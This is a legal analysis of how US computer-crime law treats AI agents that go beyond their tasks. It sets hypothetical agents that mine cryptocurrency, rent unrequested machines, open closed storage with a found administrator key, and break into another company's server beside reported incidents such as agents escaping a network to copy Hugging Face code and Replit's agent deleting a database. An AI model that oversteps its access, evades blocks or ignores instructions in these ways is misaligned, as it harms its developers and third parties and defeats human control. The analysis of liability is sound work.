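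The prosecution of Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, suggests that the customer's permission is what matters when someone enters a rented cloud server. Thompson scanned for misconfigured firewalls on servers that customers had rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment*, she sent commands to those servers and obtained credentials for the customers' accounts or roles. In 2019 she downloaded personal information on more than 100 million Capital One customers and applicants, according to Law Street Media's *Jury Finds Ex-Amazon Worker Guilty of Computer Access Crimes*. The government treated the customers as the victims. If ownership of the hardware had been decisive, the question would have been whether Amazon had given Thompson access.

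The trial judge in *Eddings* told the jury to consider whoever "controls the right of access to the computer". On a rented machine, the provider decides whether the account holder may use the service at all, and the account holder decides which people and programs may do what inside the account. For an agent on its developer's machines, the developer's permission will normally be what counts, because the provider has left that choice to the developer.

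A provider can still revoke its own permission, even if the account holder has given theirs. *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) concerned a company that gathered its users' social media contacts in one place. Facebook users had let Power Ventures use their accounts, but Facebook sent it a letter demanding that it stop and tried to block its traffic. The Ninth Circuit held that Power Ventures' continued access after the letter was without authorization. It compared the company to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box but is banned from the bank for bringing a shotgun. The friend's permission is then no longer enough. The court also said that violating a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA.

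On that reasoning, a developer does not lose authorization just because its agent mines in breach of the provider's terms. If the provider suspends the account and tells the developer to stay out, and the agent comes back through another account, the developer is in a much weaker position. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) similarly think the CFAA gives model suppliers limited recourse when users breach their terms.

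Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, whose browser assistant shops on Amazon for its users, again raised the question of whether every use needs permission from both the user and the platform. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) saw the trial court's order against Perplexity as the beginning of a rule requiring both. The law firm Ropes & Gray explains that the Ninth Circuit set that order aside in August 2026 because it concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. It therefore remains uncertain whether both permissions are needed.

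In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), hiQ had copied profiles that anyone could read without logging in, and it continued after LinkedIn told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit held that this was not access "without authorization", because a page open to everyone has no gate to raise or lower. The trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban, according to Ropes & Gray. An agent that fills in a public web form, as Claude did on the Philadelphia police website, is in a similar position under the CFAA.

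### Which cloud controls are gates?

A role that gives no access to a storage area is a very clear example of a gate. It satisfies both a strictly technical test and Zhao's broader one, because the cloud software checks the requester's identity as well as their permissions. Other controls fit the metaphor less well. The assessments below are inferences from the cases, which do not address these controls directly.

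| Control | What happens at the limit | Is it a gate under the CFAA? |
|---|---|---|
| A role that leaves out a storage area | The request fails | Almost certainly |
| A quota on rented machines | The next order fails | Possibly, though it limits quantity more than entry |
| A sandbox that blocks outgoing traffic | The connection fails | Doubtful, because it controls leaving a machine, not entering one |
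| A spending alert | Somebody receives a message | No |
| A prompt that forbids mining | Nothing | No, because it limits purpose |
| A prompt that forbids opening an area the role covers | Nothing | Unsettled |

In case A, the agent mines on machines where its developer lets it run programs. Mining uses the same access as training, so the agent has legal authorization. It is also authorized in case B, because its role covers renting machines. Renting 40 machines that nobody wanted is a misuse of access the agent had been granted. If the provider's terms prohibit mining, that prohibition also limits how the access may be used.

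Replit's agent deleted a customer's live database after being told to change nothing, but it had a credential that covered the database. Under *Van Buren*, disobeying the instruction would not by itself make that access unauthorized, even though the deletion did far more harm than the mining in case A.

Case C is different because the agent met a closed gate. Its own request for the customer records failed, and it got in with an administrator's key that somebody had left in a file. Courts have not usually accepted that a genuine credential is enough to make access authorized. In a second *Nosal* decision, from 2016, the Ninth Circuit held that former Korn/Ferry employees acted without authorization when they used the login of a colleague who had stayed, because the company had revoked their own credentials. Thompson argued that the misconfigured servers had in effect authorized her access.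 The judge rejected that defence, according to Nixon Peabody's *Hacker's CFAA "without authorization" defense rejected* (2022), and a jury later convicted her.

*Durenleau* is the best precedent on the other side, because Badaczewski also signed in with someone else's credentials. But Durenleau had lent them to her for company business, and the Third Circuit considered both women to have authorized access, as Mondaq reports. In case C, nobody lent the agent the key, and the role shows that the developer had not given it access to the records. A court would probably find that a contractor who did the same thing had exceeded authorized access.

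The contractor and the company are separate legal persons, but a court might treat the agent's acts as the developer's own. The developer would then have opened its own records in its own account, and since it controls access, it could hardly lack its own permission. The customers in the records may have other complaints, but they don't decide who may access the storage area. If the court instead attributes the act to an individual engineer who had no access to the records, that lack of access matters again. The same problem arises with the OpenAI agents that created load balancers in OpenAI's cloud using credentials they had not been issued, since OpenAI would be both intruder and victim.

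Case D doesn't raise this puzzle, because the developer's approval of its own agent can't replace permission from the company that owns the server. OpenAI's agents used genuine credentials against Hugging Face, but that would not make their access authorized, since nobody entitled to give permission had given it. *hiQ* would not support a claim of authorization either, because it involved pages that LinkedIn had published for everyone to read, whereas these agents reached private code and internal machines.

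Case D's boundary doesn't depend on where the hardware is. Two customers' programs may share one physical computer in a provider's data center. If an agent breaks out of its developer's portion and reads the other customer's files, it may have had lawful access to the computer but not to that data. According to Security Boulevard, prosecutors would then have to prove that it exceeded authorized access.

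### Why a careless role makes more conduct lawful

Suppose two developers run the same agent and keep customer records in the same kind of storage. One gives the agent a role limited to its training data, and the other gives it an administrator's role. Both tell it to leave the customer records alone, but both agents open them anyway. The first agent has to get around the limits of its role to do this, while the second uses access its role already grants. Only the first case is a plausible CFAA violation, although the instruction, the conduct and the harm are the same in both.

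Forgotten permissions can have the same effect. In *Eddings*, the charity's permission continued after Denis resigned because the charity had done nothing to end it. By analogy, if an engineer gives an agent access to a database for one job and forgets to revoke it, the agent is probably still authorized months later. A permission that nobody meant to grant, such as one caused by a typo, is harder to classify. The Third Circuit equates authorization with the owner's approval, and Thompson's conviction shows that a configuration mistake does not authorize an outsider. But an agent that already has legitimate access is not an outsider, and after *Van Buren*, a court has little reason to look beyond the role itself if the developer attached it on purpose.

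The Supreme Court criticized the government's reading of the CFAA partly because it would have made criminal liability depend on how private parties drafted their policies. Under the gate test, liability depends on how they configure their computers. That is arguably an improvement for human employees, since a failed login is much clearer than a clause in a staff handbook. The test works less well for AI agents because developers often give them broad roles so that the agents can choose their own steps. As a developer's access rules become more permissive, the CFAA covers less of the agent's misconduct.

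## Who commits the access, and whose intent counts?

The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. Nobody can prosecute or sue an AI agent, so a court has to find a person or company that intentionally accessed the computer. In August 2026 a federal appeals court considered who commits the access when an AI assistant shops for its user. *AI Gone Rogue*, an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), said that no court had yet considered how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion.

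### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI feature, the Assistant. A user can have the Assistant buy something on Amazon through the user's own account. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. It alleged that the Assistant entered password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent, in breach of Amazon's terms, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Amazon had told Perplexity to keep the Assistant off its site and had tried to block it. Perplexity got around the block by leaving out the line of text identifying the Assistant, as Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) describes.

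On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity's Assistant from Amazon while the lawsuit continued. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", according to MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*. She relied on *Power Ventures*, where a company kept using Facebook through its users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop. On this view, Perplexity was like a friend the user had sent to a shop, whom the shop could still refuse to let in.

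The Ninth Circuit threw out the order on August 4. Chesney had asked whether Perplexity had authorization, but the appeals court asked whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all, reading "access" to mean gaining entry. The Assistant runs in the browser on the user's computer. It takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to move around the site. Perplexity's servers don't communicate directly with Amazon's. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

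The Assistant could not be the one accessing Amazon either, because it is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", according to the opinion quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). The court read "whoever" to cover individuals, companies and other associations, a definition it took from the federal firearms statutes. It also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguities in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. The judges worried that if the Assistant's shopping were hacking, users who had merely asked for it might be guilty as conspirators or accomplices.

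The judges ruled only that Amazon was unlikely to win on this point, and Amazon's claims continue in the trial court, according to the legal technology vendor HaystackID. The judges wrote that they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable under tort law, and whether a company might control an agent in a way that the company itself gains entry.

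On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the panel's ruling. It argued that the panel had not deferred to Chesney's findings of fact and had refused to apply one of the court's earlier decisions, according to MLex (2026). It also argued that website owners are best placed to guard against what agents might do on their sites. The court rejected the request on September 10, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports, so the August ruling stands.

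### When the user and the developer are the same company

Perplexity won because the court could treat the user as the one who accessed Amazon. When a developer runs its own agent on rented machines, there is no separate user. The developer sets the task, starts the agent and controls the machines that send the traffic. If the agent is only a tool, the developer is most likely the one who used it.

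In case D, where the agent enters another company's server, this reasoning makes the developer the one who entered. In cases A to C, it implies that there was no unauthorized access, because the developer merely used its own tool in its own account. The same applies to the load balancers in OpenAI's cloud, where OpenAI accessed its own cloud, even if no one there wanted the result.

It seems more natural to treat the agent's traffic as the developer's access, and to consider the lack of any human decision under intent, than to say that no person accessed the server. The Ninth Circuit paid close attention to whose computer communicated with Amazon's, and by that measure the developer gained entry. One could object that the Ninth Circuit called the shopper the accesser because the shopper had asked for the shopping, whereas nobody asks for the conduct in the four cases. If a parked car rolls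 through a neighbor's fence, we wouldn't normally say that its owner entered the garden. A court could likewise hold that no person accessed the other company's server in case D.

If a court instead treated the engineer who started the agent as its user, the result in case C would depend on what the engineer had asked for. An engineer who had no access to the customer records and told the agent to find a way into them would be treated like any other defendant, despite the unusual tool. An engineer who asked only for a programming exercise would have a good defence, because they never meant to open the records.

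The ruling could also protect a separate model supplier. If the model runs on the supplier's servers but the agent's commands run on the developer's machines, the supplier receives a description of what the agent sees and sends back the next step, much as Perplexity did. It can then argue that it never gained entry to anything. That argument is weaker if the supplier also hosts the machine that runs the agent's commands. In a comment on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman warns that a provider may become the responsible actor by crossing "some undefined and currently invisible line".

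### What a prosecutor has to prove about intent

Even if the developer is the one who accessed a computer, it is guilty under § 1030(a)(2) only if the access was intentional. Congress replaced the original "knowingly" with "intentionally" in 1986. The Senate committee that reported the change said it wanted to exclude mistaken, inadvertent and careless access.

The Justice Manual, which sets policy for federal prosecutors, says they must be ready to prove that the defendant was aware of the facts that made the access unauthorized "at the time of the defendant's conduct" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). The manual is internal guidance, so it doesn't bind a court or a company that brings a civil suit. But it makes a prosecution unlikely when the people in charge of an agent learn only afterwards what it did.

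Timing is a serious obstacle to proving intent on OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI's investigators did not connect the intrusion to their own agents until a week after it ended. Nothing published so far suggests that anyone at OpenAI knew during the intrusion that the agents were inside another company's systems. A developer that watched its agent enter someone else's server and let it continue would have a much weaker defence.

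Anthropic's evaluations raise a slightly different difficulty because its staff wanted Claude to break into a machine but believed it was part of a simulation. They were like someone who hires a locksmith to open a practice door but gives the wrong address. The break-in was unauthorized because the machine belonged to a real company, which the staff did not know.

The best-known precedent for a program that did more than its author wanted is *United States v. Morris* (1991). In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Morris had tried to limit how often it would copy itself onto a machine that already had it, but he set the limit too loosely. The copies overwhelmed university, government and military computers. He argued that the government had to prove he intended the damage, but the Second Circuit held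 that intending the unauthorized access was enough.

In *Morris*, the court treated the worm's entries as its author's even though it spread without further direction from him, so a person can evidently commit access through software that nobody is directing. Under *Morris*, a prosecutor also doesn't have to show that the defendant foresaw how bad the results would be. But Morris wanted his worm to enter other people's computers. A prosecutor who used *Morris* against OpenAI would still have to show that someone there wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face, or at least some computer the agents had no permission to use.

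Cohen and colleagues propose a way around this. Section 1030(a)(5)(B) covers someone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization and "recklessly causes damage". They write that a prosecutor could argue it was reckless to give a highly capable model a hacking task with its safeguards off and a limited route to the internet. They also cite *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a federal trial court let a car owner's claim proceed after a remote software update caused unintended damage.

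This theory is weak because "recklessly" applies only to the damage. The access must still be intentional, as in § 1030(a)(2). Porsche chose to send its update to the cars, and Morris chose to release his worm onto the network. If OpenAI's staff did not intend any access to Hugging Face, carelessness about what the agents might damage there does not make the access intentional.

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record the risks they considered before switching off a safeguard, because such a record can help defend against a charge of recklessness. But the record could also support the charge. Recklessness usually means consciously disregarding a known risk, and a memo describing the risk is good evidence that the company knew about it. The record helps only if the precautions it describes were reasonable and the company took them.

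### Was the Hugging Face intrusion a crime?

At a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" throughout the reports on the incident. The result, he said, "would read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". The substitution describes the conduct effectively, because an employee who escaped a closed network, collected other people's credentials and copied private code would be in serious legal trouble, and OpenAI might be too.

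But replacing the agent with an employee also supplies the missing element of the crime. A jury can find that an employee intended these acts, and the law has rules for attributing that intent to the employer. Ohm told the same hearing that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human offenders, could limit hacking laws, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He wanted Congress to make AI developers strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault. His comparison is therefore a better argument for changing the law than for bringing charges under it.

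Leonard Bailey, former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge under the current statute. Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic asked the agents to attack these victims. Techdirt describes this view as the general consensus and adds that the incidents did little real damage compared with the Morris worm. It also quotes a TechCrunch report suggesting that prosecutors might be more eager to bring charges if the agents had come from a Chinese company. That may well be true, but it concerns which cases prosecutors choose, not what the CFAA covers.

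Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, thinks the position changes with repetition. The first company whose agents did this could say it had no idea they were capable of it. After several incidents, he argues, another one is at least "knowing". How convincing this is depends partly on how often the conduct occurs. Claude Mythos 5 went outside the exercise in about 21% of the UK AI Security Institute's runs. If a company repeated that test ten times under the same conditions, and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one such act would be

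1 − 0.79¹⁰ ≈ 0.905

or about 90%. At the rate in Anthropic's July review, roughly 0.004% of runs, the same calculation gives about 0.04%. The institute counted more than break-ins, so the first figure is too high as an estimate of hacking. Still, a company that reran such a test dozens of times with an open internet connection could hardly call the outcome a surprise.

It is less clear that this would amount to intent. A construction company that builds hundreds of towers can be nearly certain that a worker will eventually die on one of them, but we don't say that it kills workers intentionally. We ask whether it took proper precautions. Repeated incidents similarly strengthen a claim of recklessness or negligence. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that published incidents put such harm within what a company "knows or ought to know", which may be enough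 for a negligence claim. The CFAA's access offence requires more, particularly since Congress removed "knowingly" from it.

Blycha and colleagues report that California filed a civil suit against OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the company knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. That allegation concerns what OpenAI knew about its models and precautions, which is much easier to prove than an intent to enter Hugging Face.

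### How a company comes to intend something

A company has no mind of its own, so American criminal law normally treats its employees' intent as the company's. Under federal law, a company is guilty if an employee commits the offence within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court accepted this approach in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), when it attributed to a railroad the intent of managers who had given illegal rebates on sugar shipments.

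Some courts also add together what different employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller checks at once, and the bank failed to report it. The First Circuit allowed the jury to treat the bank as knowing everything its employees collectively knew. Courts have been much less willing to combine several employees' states of mind into an intent that none of them had.

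Before the intrusion, one team at OpenAI had seen the agents' message board and other staff had traced an alert to an evaluation. By combining these facts, a prosecutor might establish that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving on its own systems, but the facts don't establish that it knew the agents would enter Hugging Face, let alone that it wanted them to.

The law offers little support for treating the agent as an employee and attributing its apparent plans to the company. The Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of US agency law, describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If the program is an instrument, its logs may be excellent evidence of what happened, but the intent has to come from a human.

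Deliberate ignorance can sometimes count as knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe that a fact very probably exists and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A developer that turned off its monitoring because it expected to see break-ins might meet that test. Having weak monitoring or being slow to read the alerts would not be enough.

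### Should authorization depend on whom the agent serves?

Under the Ninth Circuit's approach, the user is the one who accesses a site when an assistant runs in their browser, but might not be when it runs the same errand from its provider's computers. In *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, a commentary for the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, Wu (2026) points out that AI companies are increasingly moving agents onto their own machines, and proposes that courts look at whose errand the agent was running instead of where its software runs.

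Under this proposal, a court would presume that a company whose agent carries out a user's task has the same authorization as the user. A website could defeat the presumption by showing that the company used a particular session for its own purposes, such as using the user's login to collect data for its own product. If the user asks the agent to buy toilet paper, sending a screenshot to the company's servers is part of the user's task.

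Wu takes the idea from agency law, where a person who acts for another has authority only for the assigned task and whatever is necessary or incidental to it. Courts have long distinguished an employee on the employer's errand from one on a "frolic" of his own. Wu also relies on *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018), in which Rimini, a support company, used automated tools prohibited by Oracle's terms to download Oracle's files for customers who were entitled to them. The Ninth Circuit held that using a forbidden method to take data does not violate California's computer access law if the taking itself is generally permitted.

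A website usually can't see what the user told the agent, which makes the test harder to apply. Wu answers that the website can examine the requests that reach its servers and obtain the rest through the exchange of evidence in a lawsuit. That seems workable for a shopping assistant, but it would be harder for a long task in which the agent makes thousands of requests and the original instruction mentions almost none of them.

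The fidelity-based test seems at first to suit an agent that stops serving its developer. ROME was supposed to be doing programming tasks, and mining was neither necessary nor incidental to them, so it looks like a frolic. Under the test, ROME might therefore be expected to have lost its authorization.

Wu's test concerns whether the company providing the agent is loyal to the user. Wu writes that the provider, not the code, can hold authority and exceed it. For ROME, the same company assigned the task and provided the agent, so there was no separate user to betray. The mining also served no known project of the developer's. When nothing connects an access to the provider's own objectives, Wu's rule treats it as authorized to the same extent as the user's own access would be. Cases A to C are therefore authorized under this rule. Case D is not, because the developer had no permission to enter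 the other company's server and so the agent had none to inherit.

The Replit case produces an equally odd result, even though two parties were involved. Deleting the customer's database did not benefit Replit, so Wu's exception would not apply. The agent's access remains authorized because the customer could have deleted the database himself.

A court could change the test and ask whether the agent itself was faithful. That test would cover the mining, but it would also revive the theory in *Citrin* that disloyalty ends permission, which is very hard to reconcile with *Van Buren*. Wu cites *Van Buren* in support of the proposal and would leave most disputes to contract and other civil law. The proposal is sensible for agents that act on other people's websites, but it was not designed for agents that misuse their own developer's account.

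Under Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, agents acting for consumers online would owe their users a duty of loyalty, according to a draft summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026). Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on July 21, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Such a duty could give a user a complaint against the provider of a disloyal agent without making the agent's conduct hacking. It would do little for a developer that is the only user of its own agent.

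### What would change under the executive order and the Hawley–Murphy bill?

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, more than a month before the Hugging Face intrusion. According to Cohen and colleagues, section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing the CFAA against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". The section specifically includes people who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully for later criminal or unlawful use.

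The order may affect which cases prosecutors pursue, but a president can't change the elements of a crime by executive order. It is also worded for cases where somebody uses AI to do something illegal, which fits a criminal who sends an agent to steal data much better than a developer whose agent went beyond its task during a test. Cohen and colleagues write that companies may now face exposure that did not exist a few months earlier. An investigation may have become more likely, but the order did not create a new offence.

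The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would amend the CFAA to impose criminal and civil liability on both the operators and the developers of AI agents, with a separate test for each. It would also let the US Attorney General and state attorneys general bring cases. These details come from *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report that gives the most detailed account of the bill. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the senators have introduced the bill, while Hawley's October 1 news release, carried by Targeted News Service, says they "announced" it.

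The next table compares these tests with the current law, using the Hugging Face intrusion as an example. The bill could not make that intrusion a crime, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

| Rule | What the accuser must show | How similar facts would fare |
|---|---|---|
| Current access offence, § 1030(a)(2) | The defendant intended the unauthorized access | Poorly, since no person is known to have intended it |
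| Current reckless damage offence, § 1030(a)(5)(B) | The defendant intended the unauthorized access and was reckless about damage | Poorly, for the same reason |
| Hawley–Murphy test for operators | The operator knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss | Uncertain, but easier to prove after repeated incidents |
| Hawley–Murphy test for developers | The developer knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and lacked reasonable safeguards | Well on knowledge, so the dispute would be about safeguards |

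The developer test would be the larger change. Any company that measures its model's hacking ability knows that the model can hack, and by late 2026 the maker of almost any advanced programming agent should know this. Liability would then depend mostly on whether the safeguards were reasonable. That is close to an ordinary negligence standard, which is unusual for a serious crime. According to 葉, Murphy said that executives could go to prison.

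The bill seems to be aimed at harm to other people. At the hearing, Hawley gave the examples of an agent that crashes a hospital's emergency room and one that shuts down a bank. Case D fits that purpose well. Cases A and B probably fall outside the bill, because 葉's summary ties liability to hacking, and an agent that mines on its allotted machines or rents more with a valid role hasn't hacked anything under current law. The developer's $124,000 in cloud charges in case B is a loss, but it doesn't make renting the machines hacking.

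Case C is harder to classify. If the amended law judged the agent's conduct as though a person had done it, using an administrator's key it had found to open a closed storage area could count as hacking. But the developer is the operator, the maker of the agent and the owner of the account, so a civil claim would be pointless because it would be suing itself. A prosecution would punish the developer for failing to stop a break-in to its own records, which might make some sense for the sake of the customers whose data was in them. Much would depend on whether the final wording requires damage or loss to someone else.

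The bill could matter more for misuse inside an account when one company makes the agent and another runs it. If the account holder in case C had bought its agent from a supplier that knew the agent could hack but had built in no reasonable safeguards, the account holder would be a separate victim and could sue the supplier. In case B, an account holder with the same supplier would face larger charges but probably have no claim under the amended CFAA, because the agent had permission to rent the machines.

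## How does the law treat a person who does the same thing?

Courts in the United States and Australia have convicted several people of mining cryptocurrency on computers that somebody else owned or rented. Some of them had valid access to the machines, like the agent in cases A and B, but were still convicted because prosecutors could bring charges that don't require unauthorized access. Those charges apply only when a person acted intentionally and the victim was someone other than that person.

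### Five people who mined at someone else's expense

Nicholas Berthaume's conduct was the closest to case A. His job as a communications analyst at the Federal Reserve Board gave him access to some of its servers. Bialek (2017) reports in *Statement of Mark Bialek, Inspector General for the Board of Governors* that Berthaume installed software on one of them to earn bitcoins and changed some security safeguards so he could reach the server from home. Investigators couldn't determine how much he earned.

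Jonathan Khoo also had valid access, as a contractor who archived data and supported software at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. In early 2018 he mined cryptocurrency on two of its supercomputers for just over a month. The magistrate found that the mining had caused no permanent impairment but had slowed the machines and caused a "loss of productivity", according to iTnews' *CSIRO IT contractor spared jail for mining Monero on supercomputer*. The Australian Federal Police's *Sydney man sentenced for unlawful cryptocurrency mining using CSIRO supercomputers* (2020) lists medical research and climate modelling among the work that lost computing time.

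Joshua Armbrust no longer had a job that gave him access when he began mining cryptocurrency through Digital River's AWS account. He had resigned from the payment processing company ten months earlier, in February 2020, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Minnesota Man Pleads Guilty in “Cryptojacking” Scheme* (2025).

Paige Thompson, the former Amazon engineer who took Capital One's data, also mined cryptocurrency. According to the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Thompson* (2025), she used stolen credentials to create new servers in AWS customers' accounts, much as the agent does in case B. Thompson kept the coins she mined on servers the customers paid for.

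Charles O. Parks III deceived the cloud providers themselves. He opened numerous accounts with two of them under various names and companies, and told one that he was building a training business for 10,000 students. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme* explains that neither the business nor the students existed.

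| Person | Access | Value mined | Cost to victims | Offence | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berthaume | Valid, through his job | Unknown | Unknown | Conversion of government property | 12 months' probation, $5,000 fine |
| Khoo | Valid, through his contract | A$9,422 | A$76,668 | Unauthorised modification of data to cause impairment | 15 months served in the community, with 300 hours of community service |
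| Armbrust | None after he resigned | Over $7,000 | Over $45,000 | Computer fraud | Not yet set when he pleaded guilty in 2025 |
| Thompson | None | Unknown | At least $40 million, including the data theft | Wire fraud and six CFAA counts | About 100 days already served, five years' probation |
| Parks | Obtained by deceit | Nearly $1 million | Over $3.5 million | Wire fraud | A year and a day in prison |

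The Ninth Circuit threw out Thompson's sentence as unreasonably light, but the trial judge imposed it again, as CyberScoop's *Court reimposes original sentence for Capital One hacker* reports.

The charges largely depended on how each person got access. Berthaume and Khoo had permission to use the machines, so the cases against them concerned taking computer time and slowing the system. Armbrust and Thompson had no permission, which made hacking charges straightforward. Parks got his accounts by lying to the providers.

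This pattern is only a rough guide to what a court would decide. Everyone except Thompson pleaded guilty, so no judge had to test those charges against a serious defence. Berthaume's plea also came nearly five years before *Van Buren*, when some courts would still have accepted a hacking charge.

### Fraud, with and without hacking

Wire fraud means using interstate communications, such as the internet, in a scheme to get money or property by deception. It carries up to 20 years in prison and doesn't require unauthorized access. That made it a natural charge for Parks, because the providers had opened his accounts willingly.

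Thompson's case was less obviously fraud, since she dealt with computers rather than people. In her indictment, the Department of Justice argued that each time she sent a copying command with a stolen credential, she implicitly claimed to have permission to send it. On that theory, a person who used the administrator's key they found in case C might also be committing fraud. The theory doesn't fit cases A and B, where the credential is the user's own.

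The CFAA (*18 U.S.C. § 1030*) also has a fraud offence, in subsection (a)(4). It covers someone who, with intent to defraud, accesses a protected computer without authorization or in excess of it and so obtains "anything of value". This fits mining better than the access offence does, because it does not require the offender to obtain information. Congress evidently had computer time in mind, since it exempted frauds that seek and obtain only the use of the computer, if that use is worth no more than $5,000 in a year.

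The mining in case A uses $100 worth of computing an hour, so it would pass the $5,000 limit after 50 hours. Case B would pass it in two and a half hours. But a charge under § 1030(a)(4) would fail in both cases, however much computing time the person took, because the offence requires unauthorized access and neither case involves it.

### Damage as a separate offence

Under Section 1030(a)(5)(A), the damage must be unauthorized, but the access need not be. The provision applies to someone who knowingly sends a program or command and, as a result, "intentionally causes damage without authorization".

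The Fifth Circuit decided *United States v. Thomas* (2017) on that difference. Thomas was the IT operations manager at ClickMotive, a company that hosted web pages. Upset that a coworker had been fired, he deleted files, disabled backups and diverted emails, and the company spent over $130,000 on repairs. He argued that his job gave him full access to the system and required him to "damage" it. The court upheld his conviction because he had no permission to do that particular damage.

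Under *Thomas*, a broad role no longer settles whether an act was authorized, which brings the law much closer to the idea of intended scope. The damage offence would fit well if a person with a valid credential did what Replit's agent did and deliberately deleted a live database after being told to change nothing.

Whether mining counts as damage is less clear. The CFAA defines damage as "any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system ...". Mining that takes a quarter of the processors away from training arguably makes the training system less available. Prosecutors charged Thompson on this theory in a separate count about the mining programs she ran on customers' servers. In its *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Counts 2 Through 8* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington pointed out that her arguments about access didn't apply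 to that count because it had different elements.

The jury convicted Thompson on six of the seven CFAA counts, but the Ninth Circuit's opinion doesn't identify the other count. Thompson dropped her appeal, so the appeals court never had to decide whether mining is damage. A miner could object that the aim was to earn coins and the slowdown was only a side effect, but that objection is weaker if the miner knew the processors were busy.

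The damage offence fits case B less well than case A. Forty new machines take nothing away from the eight that are training, unless they use up a quota and stop engineers from renting machines they need. The harm is a large bill, which the statute doesn't count as damage. The other two damage offences, § 1030(a)(5)(B) and (C), both require unauthorized access, so they don't help.

### Taking computer time

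Berthaume's offence, conversion, is related to theft. It means treating someone else's property as one's own in a way that seriously interferes with the owner's rights. The federal version, 18 U.S.C. § 641, protects any "thing of value" belonging to the United States.

In *United States v. Collins* (1995), the D.C. Circuit held that a person can convert computer time. Peter Collins, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, had used a classified computer system to write newsletters and keep a competition calendar for amateur ballroom dancers. One judge disagreed with the holding because he thought the law too ambiguous to cover something so intangible. But all three judges agreed that the government had not proved conversion of the computer time, because no evidence showed that Collins's typing had kept anyone from official work. Collins had also used the agency's photocopiers to make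 at least 56,500 copies, by the government's count, and the court upheld his conviction only on that basis.

Under *Collins*, it matters whether the processors were busy. A person who slowed down a government training run, as the agent in case A slows down its developer's, would probably be guilty of conversion, but a person who mined overnight on otherwise idle machines might not be. Since § 641 covers only federal property, a private company would have to rely on state law.

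California has a law that fits mining more directly. The California Penal Code's *Section 502* (2024), subdivision (c)(3), makes it an offence to use computer services, which include computer time, or cause someone or something else to use them, "knowingly and without permission". The prosecutor doesn't have to show that the offender obtained information, damaged anything or deceived anyone. If the services are worth more than $950, the sentence can be up to three years. Case A would reach that amount in under ten hours. An "owner or lessee" who suffers a loss can also sue, and a developer that rents its machines should qualify.

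The section's exemption for employees suggests that permission to use a machine for training isn't permission to use it for any purpose. The exemption protects acts within the scope of employment, which it defines as those "reasonably necessary to the performance of their work assignment". There would be less need for it if a working login always counted as permission. The ROME team applied a similar test when it noted that its tasks didn't require mining. By that standard, an engineer who mined on training machines would be outside the exemption.

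A second exemption protects employees who use computer services outside their work if they cause no injury, or if the services are worth no more than $250 in total. "Injury" means altering, deleting, damaging or destroying something, or shutting out legitimate users. Because "or" joins the two conditions, an employee could argue that mining thousands of dollars' worth of computer time is exempt if it causes no such injury. A prosecutor would probably answer that installing mining software alters the system.

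### What is left when nobody asked for the mining

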